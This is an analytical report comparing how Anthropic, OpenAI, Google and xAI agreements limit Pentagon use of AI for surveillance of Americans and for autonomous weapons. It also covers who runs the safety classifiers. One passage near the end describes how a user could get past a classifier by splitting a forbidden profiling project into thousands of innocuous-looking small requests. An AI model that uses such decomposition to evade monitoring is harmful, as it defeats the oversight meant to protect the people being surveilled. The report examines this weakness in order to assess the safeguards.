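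Michael argued that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. This is a good reason to have several suppliers, whoever was right about Anthropic's limits. His remarks about harm are less persuasive. He said the Pentagon must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). But markets work mainly for buyers, and a person whom the military wrongly tracks or targets is not the buyer and cannot switch suppliers.

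Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform on 31 August. Officials had said in December that Grok, ChatGPT and Claude would soon be added, but the dispute ended the plan for Claude. According to Vincent, Starshield AI supplies Grok on the platform. The Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for work that involves many documents, such as planning, logistics and administration.

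One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, which had no API access and no connection to email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

### The NSA and Mythos

During the same months, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the ban, according to a 1 May report in Breaking Defense. Anthropic had not yet released the model to the public, and it was said to have significant cyber warfare capabilities. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the March removal order should have applied to it unless it had an exemption.

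The terms of the NSA's access are not public. Anthropic's defence policy already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the NSA could have used Mythos for them without settling the dispute over surveillance and weapons. The reported use is awkward for a government that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but not necessarily contradictory, because an agency can use a model to look for software flaws on isolated computers without trusting it in a military operation.

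## What each agreement allows in surveillance of Americans

The government can learn a lot about Americans from data it buys, and American law has no clear rule against giving that data to a model. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance even where it was lawful. In March, OpenAI announced a sentence about purchased data. Nobody has reported that Google's or xAI's contract contains a binding limit on the use of such data.

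### The law that "lawful" refers to

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and specify what they may search. But for decades, under the third-party doctrine, courts generally held that people lost this protection for records they shared with a business, such as a bank.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, governs electronic spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. To tap an American's phone, the government must normally persuade a secret court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. If an American emails a target in Lyon, the agency gets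 that email too. Officials call this "incidental collection". As The Intercept points out, the term means only that the American was not the target, not that anyone made a mistake.

President Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981 to govern intelligence work more generally, including most collection abroad. Agencies may gather information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon set out its procedures in a 2016 manual. Its intelligence staff need an authorised mission, and they may not collect information on US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest. But for such a mission they may collect "publicly available" information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can buy.

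The Posse Comitatus Act restricts data analysis by the military less than arrests and searches by soldiers, because a separate statute lets the military give civilian police relevant information from its ordinary operations. The military has had recent reasons to take an interest in protests. In 2025, President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to police six American cities, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

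### What agencies can buy

Agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) in March, and the Pentagon has done so. The Intercept cites a declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on such purchases, including the Pentagon's. Senator Ron Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed "vast amounts of Americans' location, web browsing, and other data, for years".

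Most of the rules above concern how the government obtains information, and they put fewer limits on what an agency may work out from information it already has. A data broker's file might list a phone's advertising identifier with thousands of times and places, but no name. If a model also has property records, it can find where the phone spends each night, look up who lives there, and describe that person's job, church and doctor. A model can do this for every phone in the file, while an analyst has only ever had time to do it for a few.

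The Pentagon appears to have wanted permission for this kind of work. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times, says that Emil Michael pushed for the right to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including location and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed chatbot queries, Google searches and credit card transactions. The Times also reported that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a legally binding promise about unclassified commercial data. If that is right, Anthropic was willing to rely on the law for court-supervised collection but insisted on its own limit for commercial data, where the law left the biggest gap.

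### What changed during 2026

The biggest legal change was the US Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google hand over location records for phones within 150 metres of the bank. The records located a phone to within about 20 metres, roughly every two minutes. The court held that acquiring them was a search, even though they covered only a short period and a company held them. It did not accept that people give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It left a lower court to decide whether this search was reasonable.

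Because the police had obtained a warrant, the justices did not have to decide whether buying the same records would also be a search. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that payment should make no difference. That seems the better reading, because the decision depends on what phone users expect, and a sale they never hear about does not change their expectations. The government can reply that brokers sell the records willingly, so it has not forced anyone to hand them over. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has also claimed that buying data tied to advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers falls outside the Fourth Amendment. Laperruque and Ringrose call that claim spurious, because the identifiers can be traced back to people.

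They do not expect the courts to settle the question soon. Agencies buy data in secret, so the people affected rarely learn enough to sue, and the warrant in *Chatrie* was seven years old when the court ruled. Lopez (2026) notes in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that judges will mostly apply the ruling in criminal cases, when a defendant tries to exclude evidence. A military intelligence project that never leads to a prosecution would not reach a judge that way. Lopez calls the purchase of such data "an enormous loophole", which a pending Senate bill would narrow.

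If courts extend *Chatrie* to purchases, buying location records in bulk without a warrant could become unlawful under all the contracts without any change to their wording. The Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers approved such purchases years before the ruling. In March, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to use such data at scale. She described the Pentagon's practice poorly, but her legal argument about location data is now stronger.

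Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. According to Michigan Public (2026), Congress had seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. Criminal Legal News reports that Congress also failed to pass a warrant requirement for data bought from brokers.

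*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues despite the lapse, under a one-year certification that the surveillance court approved in March, and that companies must still comply. The administration asked Congress in November to restore the law, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats wanted to do so before the new Congress arrived. Neither the lapse nor a renewal affects purchased data, which agencies acquire without using Section 702.

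The White House loosened its AI policy with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. The framework that accompanied the earlier memorandum prohibited some uses of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, including freedom of assembly. EPIC, a privacy group, says the new memorandum calls for AI use "consistent with" civil liberties and privacy law but gives agencies little guidance on how to comply.

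OpenAI says its contract preserves the surveillance laws and policies of February 2026, when the Biden framework still existed. Even if that is generally true, the published intelligence clause would probably not preserve this prohibition. The clause lists the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives, but no White House framework for AI.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Trump also used the June memorandum to order the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. OpenAI's March wording is such a restriction if it prohibits any lawful use. The government has not said publicly whether the order affects that wording.

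### The Pentagon's position

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, adding that it "is illegal", according to AP. OpenAI wrote that it was clear in its negotiations that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use the system for it.

Whether this is reassuring depends on what the Pentagon means by surveillance. No statute defines "mass surveillance" or bans it by that name. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", but that definition mainly concerns intercepting communications and monitoring people with devices, and does not obviously cover analysing purchased data. If the Pentagon uses the word in that sense, Parnell could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal while Pentagon lawyers approved buying location records covering millions of people.

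Michael's reported request for commercial bulk data, made in the same week as Parnell's statement, makes this narrow reading more likely. If the Pentagon had considered all such analysis of Americans illegal, a ban would have barely limited what it could do. The request does not prove that the Pentagon planned to profile Americans, because commercial data also has foreign uses, such as finding phones that visit a Russian naval base. The Pentagon was also refusing on principle to let suppliers prohibit anything lawful.

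### The operative words

| Company | Main words on surveillance | Does it prohibit lawful surveillance? | Does it mention purchased data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its removal | "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans" | Yes | Not in the court's description |
| OpenAI, February | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI, March | "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons | Probably, if the wording is in force | Yes |
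| Google | "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Probably not | Not in the reported words |
| xAI | Any lawful use, according to press reports | No known limit | No known wording |

The words quoted for Anthropic come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which was describing the company's usage policy. The policy's ban on mass surveillance did not depend on another law, but the word "mass" is somewhat open to interpretation. Compiling files on every resident of Chicago would clearly count, but compiling files on 30 activists might not.

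Techdirt, a technology policy blog, argues that the word "unconstrained" in OpenAI's February text may allow everything the NSA already does, because the agency would say that all its programmes have rules. Lawfare, a national security law site, argues more broadly that OpenAI defined its limits through outside laws and policies, and so in effect left the Pentagon to interpret them.

The March sentences are much stronger, but critics have focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept anonymously that "intentionally" was "the get out of jail free card right there". The official expected the Pentagon to do more or less what it wanted and then say it had not meant to. Jake Laperruque warned in Tech Policy Press that the two words could "dramatically undercut" the clause when large datasets contain Americans' information.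 EFF noted that the government has for years described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental.

The suspicion goes back to at least 2013, when Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency routinely collected huge amounts of such data.

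A word like "intentionally" is still reasonable. Almost any large collection of foreign intelligence contains some Americans' information, and without such a word the Pentagon could breach the contract whenever a model read an email from a foreign target to someone in Ohio. Anthropic seems to have accepted this too, if it was willing to let the NSA use Claude on FISA material. The danger comes later, when an analyst searches the collected data for a particular American. That search is deliberate even if the collection was incidental, but government lawyers could argue that the surveillance ended when the agency acquired the data. A ban on searches for US persons, whatever the reason for collecting the data, could have closed this gap.

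Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel whose political group Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" if a model built dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. The second March sentence partly addresses this concern because it also covers "tracking" and "monitoring" and refers to commercially acquired information. But nobody has published definitions of those words, and a dossier that a model compiles once from old records might not count as "monitoring".

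OpenAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about specific contract language. In its own post, it says more generally that mass surveillance with its models "cannot happen" because of the contract, existing law, its safety stack and its staff's involvement. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post that cautiously supports the deal, puts less weight on the contract. It expresses hope that mass collection and de-anonymisation of personal data will become a tracked risk like cyberattacks and bioweapons, and presents the safeguards as the real test. Those who defend the deal because of its safeguards are relying on OpenAI to detect breaches, which is hard on a classified network.

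### Profiling the people at a protest

Suppose 20,000 people attend a peaceful antiwar protest, and a Pentagon office buys phone location records for the area from a broker. The office asks a model to list the phones that were there, trace each one to a home, find the owner's name and write a profile of the owner's work, associates and attendance at other protests.

The office would first need a legal justification. Monitoring the protesters solely for their opinions might violate the First Amendment and, if the office does intelligence work, would violate the Pentagon's manual. The word "solely" leaves room for a second purpose, so the office could write that it was looking for foreign agents who had organised the protest, or for threats to a nearby base. Government lawyers would also have to conclude that *Chatrie* does not apply to purchases. They might be wrong, but in practice their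 opinion would decide whether the project went ahead.

**Anthropic.** The project would breach Anthropic's usage policy even if Pentagon lawyers approved it, because profiling thousands of Americans without individual suspicion is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading. The policy would probably allow the office to use Claude to trace only one man in the crowd if it had evidence against him.

**OpenAI.** Under the February text, the office would have a good chance of succeeding. It could argue that records on sale to anyone are not "private information", and that an approved purpose and written procedures constrained its work. Giving the profiles to the police to help them make arrests might conflict with the clause on domestic law enforcement, but that clause exempts whatever other laws permit.

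The March wording should prohibit the project, because the office set out to identify and profile Americans and used purchased data to do it. Its lawyers would probably argue that the foreign agents were the real target and everyone else's data was incidental. That argument would be weak if the office asked for profiles of all 20,000 people. It would be stronger if the office asked the model only to flag phones that had also visited a foreign embassy, even though the model would have to examine everyone's movements. The lawyers might also claim that a file of advertising identifiers is not "personal or identifiable information", but that argument would fail once the office asked for names.

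**Google.** The parties agree that Gemini "should not" be used for such a project, at least without appropriate human oversight. The office could cite its analysts' review of the profiles as that oversight, and the sentence probably creates no duty anyway. Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, described the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios. Under the reported terms, Google cannot veto the project if it is lawful.

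If press reports of its terms are complete, xAI's agreement allows any lawful surveillance of Americans. The company could not object to a lawful project under the contract, and it would have no published principle to cite in a complaint.

The results would differ for protesters who are not US persons, such as foreign students on visas. OpenAI's March wording protects only "U.S. persons and nationals", and Anthropic's policy refers to "Americans". Google's phrase, "domestic mass surveillance", describes where the surveillance happens, so it arguably includes the students. This makes Google's description the widest, although the sentence it appears in probably doesn't protect anyone.

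### The exclusion of the NSA

Which agency runs the project could also matter, because OpenAI says that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use its services. The NSA is the part of the Pentagon that handles raw Section 702 data, so this exclusion, if binding, would keep OpenAI's models away from one of the government's largest stores of Americans' incidentally collected messages.

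The published sentences do not mention the exclusion, and former officials doubted that it was binding. Carson doubted it because it would keep OpenAI's tools from agencies doing urgent intelligence analysis for the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, who worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that a real restriction on the NSA would be in the contract, not in a tweet.

Rozenshtein's argument is stronger. The Pentagon could have used other companies' models for the Iran work. It could also have used OpenAI's models outside the excluded agencies, because military commands have their own intelligence staff. OpenAI's February text has a clause that begins "For intelligence activities", so the drafters apparently expected some intelligence work. In the protest example, the exclusion would stop the Defense Intelligence Agency from using OpenAI's models for the project,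 but perhaps not an intelligence office in a military command.

The exclusion may be missing from the published sentences for an innocent reason. The contract could exclude the NSA simply by not listing it among the authorised users, without any clause that mentions it. But the Pentagon could then add the agency later without removing a prohibition. Axios reported that Sam Altman said serving the NSA would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which suggests an arrangement of this kind, whereas OpenAI's post refers to "a new agreement". Either way, OpenAI would have to consent, so the exclusion would last only as long as the company wanted it to.

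Mulligan wrote on X that she would like to work with the agency "if the right safeguards were in place", but she did not say what those safeguards would be.

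## What each agreement allows in autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a single detailed policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but no equivalent on surveillance. OpenAI's contract cites the directive by date, and Google's reported wording echoes it. The directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. About 130 countries have expressed support for a binding international agreement on such weapons, but the United States has not, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore leaves the Pentagon a lot of freedom to use AI in autonomous weapons.

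### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the first version of its policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop still counts as autonomous if it can fire without the operator.

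A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and time the shot. The operator may select either a single target or a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous.

Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic found the same gap in the 2012 version. The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to release a weapon over a certain area for a certain time and letting it choose its own targets. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023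 rewrite, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The testing rules are more specific and require the Pentagon to test both kinds of weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. It needs enough evidence that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator. The weapon must also keep failures to a minimum, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

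Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Emil Michael, who rejected Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons, is one of the three who must approve development, because he is the under secretary for research and engineering.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, so the missile defence battery that complicated the Anthropic talks would probably be exempt. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, which the site took to mean that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the requirement.

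The deputy secretary can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, so they would formally still apply, but the three officials would not have to check the test results before troops received the weapon.

The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

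### The overdue revision

On 5 June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July Just Security described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is the best public guide to its policy. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the changes, and the same order called for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

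The update has to fit the policy in Trump's memorandum, which requires AI systems to be "controllable". The memorandum defines this as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A weapon that chooses its own targets would meet that definition if an officer watched it and could switch it off, even if the officer approved none of its attacks.

In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rapid revision of the directive could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. A looser directive would loosen xAI's terms, and probably OpenAI's, but it would not have changed Anthropic's ban.

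The Pentagon is also planning to rely much more on these weapons. It requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, up from $225 million when it created the group in late 2025, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. In early October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for firming up the plan, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

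### The four positions

| Company | Main words on weapons | Does it prohibit lawful uses? | Human role required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its removal | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Yes | A person involved in selecting or attacking targets |
| OpenAI | Will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a rule requires human control | No | Whatever existing rules require |
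| Google | "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Probably not | Not defined in the reported words |
| xAI | Any lawful use, according to press reports | No known limit | Whatever existing rules require |

Anthropic's ban was the strongest, but its terms were not precise. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop "entirely", so it is not entirely clear whether the ban covered weapons that an operator supervises. Anthropic offered an exception for missile defence, which suggests that it thought the ban did cover them, since it would not otherwise have needed an exception. Horowitz did not object to Anthropic's position but disliked the phrase "fully autonomous weapons". He told the podcast host Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "nobody knows what they mean" by it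 and that everyone should use the same terms.

OpenAI's prohibition applies only where another rule "requires human control", but the directive calls for human judgement, which a commander can exercise before launch. Once an autonomous weapon has passed the senior review, Pentagon lawyers could argue that no rule requires human control of it and that OpenAI's prohibition therefore does not apply.

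OpenAI could reply that other rules fill the gap. Horowitz told Schneider that the law of war and the Pentagon's guidance on the use of force, rather than the directive, keep people involved on the battlefield. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. These duties make a person responsible for an attack, but a commander can meet them when deciding to launch, without approving each target.

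The clause would still have some effect. Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously unless it has been through the senior review or falls under an exemption. If a unit let an OpenAI model choose such a weapon's targets without approval, the unit would break Pentagon policy and arguably the contract.

Google's sentence covers more than OpenAI's because it names "target selection" and does not depend on another rule. It probably creates no duty, however, because it says "should" rather than "shall". Its qualifier also resembles one that Anthropic had resisted. According to an extract from The Atlantic in Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, the Pentagon had offered Anthropic a pledge on autonomous weapons but added phrases such as "as appropriate". Such wording would have let the government decide for itself what was appropriate.

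### A drone without a link

Suppose an army unit sends a drone into an area ten kilometres across where enemy tanks are hiding. Jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone searches by itself. It compares its camera images with what it has learned about one model of tank and attacks the first match. The commander chose the area, the time and the type of target, but never saw the tank.

Under the directive, this is an autonomous weapon because the commander named a type of tank, not a particular group of tanks. The Pentagon could field it after testing, a legal review and the two rounds of senior approval. Transformer reports that the Bumblebee drone used in Ukraine can finish an attack by itself after a person has picked the target. Under the directive, that drone would be semi-autonomous. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

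Anthropic's policy would forbid the Pentagon from using Claude to run the tank-hunting drone. OpenAI's clause probably would not stop the Pentagon from using an OpenAI model if the drone had passed the review. Under Google's terms, the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini this way unless the commander's choice of area and target type counts as appropriate oversight. xAI's reported terms would allow this use as long as the attack was lawful.

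The military would be unlikely to choose any of these companies' main models for autonomous weapons. Horowitz said such weapons would use a narrow image-recognition program trained on, for example, pictures of Russian tanks. He found it hard to imagine a large language model passing the Pentagon's own review for this use. He also said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking Anthropic for a model for this purpose, which suggests that Anthropic's ban mattered mostly for future uses.

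A large language model could still help to write or test the drone's software. OpenAI's clause does not seem to cover that, since a model that writes code is not directing a weapon. Google's phrase "used for" might cover it. Anthropic applied to enter the drone-swarm contest that Google withdrew from, so it apparently thought some development work was acceptable.

### Why a model in the cloud can still choose targets

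OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because its contract covers only cloud deployment, in which the models run in a data centre. It argues that such a weapon would need a model running on the drone or missile itself, known as "edge" deployment. The published clauses do not mention the cloud-only limit.

The argument holds for the drone in the last example, which could not have reached a data centre through the jamming. Horowitz was broadly sympathetic to it, given current technology. He reasoned that effective autonomous weapons generally will not have data links, and that a weapon without continuous human oversight has no access to the cloud.

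But a link can carry messages between machines with nobody watching. A model in a data centre could study satellite images, pick out a missile launcher and send its coordinates to an armed drone in flight. A small program on the drone would steer it. The link has to last only long enough to deliver the coordinates, so jamming it afterwards would not save the launcher. If no person approved the target, the model and the drone would together have selected and attacked it. The directive's definition depends on whether an operator intervenes and does not mention where the software runs.

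Anthropic had already rejected a cloud-only compromise for this reason. The Atlantic's source said the company saw the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks in the field can connect drones to data centres. Hvylya, a news site that summarised the article, says OpenAI accepted a strikingly similar arrangement within hours. The account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the talks, but Transformer also supports the technical point. It describes drones of a kind already used in Ukraine that recognise targets with a cheap onboard computer while other processing happens in the cloud.

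CSIS comes to a similar conclusion, although its paper argues for faster American work on military autonomy rather than restraint. The paper says the directive should count targeting software as an autonomous weapon if the software can select and attack targets without an operator. It argues that people still tend to apply the term only to the drone or missile, although the important decision may happen in the software that commands it.

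Claude reached its first classified network through Amazon's cloud, so cloud deployment does not clearly distinguish OpenAI's arrangement from Anthropic's. Running a model in the cloud may keep it off the weapon itself, but it doesn't ensure that a person is involved in choosing the target.

### Hundreds of targets in an hour

Suppose a headquarters gives a model thousands of drone images, intercepted messages and old intelligence reports. The model identifies 240 possible targets, ranks them by military value and writes a short justification for each. One officer has an hour to approve or reject them, about 15 seconds per target, and aircraft attack only the targets the officer approves.

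The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous when software suggests and ranks targets but an operator selects them. The Pentagon would have to test such a weapon but would not need three senior officials to approve it. The Pentagon might also say that the directive does not apply to a program for analysing intelligence because the program is not a weapon system. A House committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change".

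None of the four companies' terms forbids this use. Anthropic's ban does not cover it because of the officer's approval, and Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning in his statement among the military work Claude already did. OpenAI's model would not be directing a weapon "independently" or taking over a decision that requires a person's approval, because a person approves. The Pentagon could describe the officer's review as the human oversight mentioned in Google's sentence. xAI's reported standard requires only that the attacks be lawful.

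The reported contract terms do not set a minimum time or standard for an officer's review of a target. Critics could reasonably argue that 15 seconds is not "appropriate" oversight under Google's wording, or that an officer who approves every suggestion is not really deciding. The law of war requires care in choosing targets, so an attack that followed a careless review could be illegal and fall outside all four companies' terms. But to establish that, a supplier would need to know how the officer had reviewed that target.

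Horowitz worried more about software that advises commanders than about a rogue drone swarm. He said the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting and command software, might give commanders increasingly specific recommendations. Automation bias could then lead them to trust it more than its reliability justified. He was more concerned about senior leaders than troops in the field, because leaders are not necessarily subject to the same training and procedures. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September also warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

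### Maven and the Iran war

In the war that began on 28 February, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The Pentagon's AI chief gave a sworn figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, which is half that rate. Both figures could be right if US forces struck far more targets on one day than on the others.

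The two figures show that the military was attacking fast enough for hurried approval to be a realistic danger. They don't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many officers could have worked at the same time and planners may have studied some targets long before the war.

According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which ran the bombing campaign, had used Claude in it for work that included "target identification". The six-month phase-out had just begun, and Anthropic's policy still applied to the military's use of Claude. That policy did not forbid identifying targets for people to approve.

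On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is still disputed. Newsweek says that press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

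When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in that strike, he said he did not know. In June he also said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). That may be true, but Anthropic could not see how the military used the model, so Amodei was probably relying on the Pentagon's rules and assurances.

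If a person approved the Minab strike, it did not breach Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons, even if Claude helped choose the target. The same would be true of the other companies' weapons clauses. AI may also have had nothing to do with the error. Horowitz pointed out that since the 1980s, radar-seeking missiles have been able to home in on a radar without human supervision, even one on the roof of a school. A human analyst can also rely on an old map.

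A model can make an old error harder to catch. If a database still lists a building as a military site, the model may rank it highly as a target and write a convincing justification based on the same outdated record. An officer with 15 seconds to review the summary might have no reason to ask for a new photograph. The officer's approval would satisfy a rule about human involvement without correcting the mistake.

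A contract could address this danger by requiring recent images of every target, or by limiting how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. The Pentagon would object that mobile missile launchers can move before anyone finishes the extra checks. This objection is serious for launchers but much weaker for buildings, which don't move.

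## Who controls the safety filters and who can see violations

A supplier can object to a use of its model on a classified network only if it learns about that use, which it might do through its own monitoring, staff on site or the customer. OpenAI says it has both monitoring and on-site staff. Anthropic had no monitoring data it could read, and little is known about Google's and xAI's arrangements. Control of the filters also matters because a filter can block a request that nobody outside the Pentagon would hear about.

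### Anthropic could not read the risk scores

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had only its contract to rely on, because it could see neither the military's prompts nor the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded. Anthropic also could not count on tightening the limits later by training a stricter model. The Pentagon did not dispute that it decided when to deploy new Claude models, so it could have kept using an old one.

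The Pentagon tested each new Anthropic model and audited the company's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The court noted that the government did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

### What OpenAI says it can do

OpenAI claims much more control than Anthropic had. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. A classifier is a program that estimates whether a request or reply belongs to a forbidden category. The system can then block the request or flag it for a person to check.

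The contract wording that OpenAI published sets out what the Pentagon may do with the models, but not who runs the filters or reads the flagged prompts. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that it has "full discretion".

A classifier would probably flag a prompt asking for profiles of everyone who attended a protest. But a military office that wanted those profiles could write software that sends the model thousands of small requests, such as matching coordinates to an address or summarising one person's work history. Each request would look like ordinary clerical work. To recognise the project, OpenAI would have to examine the requests together and know something about their purpose.

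Secrecy also limits what OpenAI could do about a flagged prompt. If the prompts are classified, only people with clearance could read them. A cleared researcher who found evidence of mass surveillance could report it to the Pentagon's inspector general, but could not lawfully describe it to uncleared colleagues or the press.

OpenAI says it will have cleared engineers helping the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, supports the claim about engineers, whose job is to help the military set up and use the system. An engineer at a military headquarters might still notice a forbidden project that the filters had missed, but would depend on the unit for access to its work.

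The role of the safety researchers is less clear. In discussions of weapons, a person "in the loop" usually approves each attack. OpenAI does not say that its researchers approve anything. They might review flagged prompts every day or only advise on system improvements every few months.

OpenAI's claims are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Emil Michael warned in his memorandum of 2 March, three days after OpenAI's deal, that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic had no technical means of doing so, though a company that runs and updates filters on a live system might have the means to do it.

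Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI with a power that it considered too dangerous for Anthropic to have. Government lawyers did eventually base their case against Anthropic on trust rather than technology. Alternatively, OpenAI may have less power than it suggests. The Pentagon might test each new filter before allowing it on the network, as it does with new Claude models. Such testing would be sensible for a military system, but it would also let the Pentagon delay or reject a stricter filter.

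### The blacked-out oversight section

The "System Oversight" section of the February amendment might answer some of these questions, but the government redacted all of it. From the heading alone, the section could give OpenAI a right to check how the military uses its models, or it could describe how the Pentagon supervises the system and OpenAI's staff, so its existence only weakly supports OpenAI's account.

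The Google and xAI papers released to The Intercept contain no such section. This is little evidence of what either company's classified-network agreement says, because the papers did not include those agreements. Neither agreement appears to have become public since.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The same lawsuit produced an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract, numbered P00003, that raises doubts about how freely OpenAI sets its models' refusals. According to The Intercept, the contract required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

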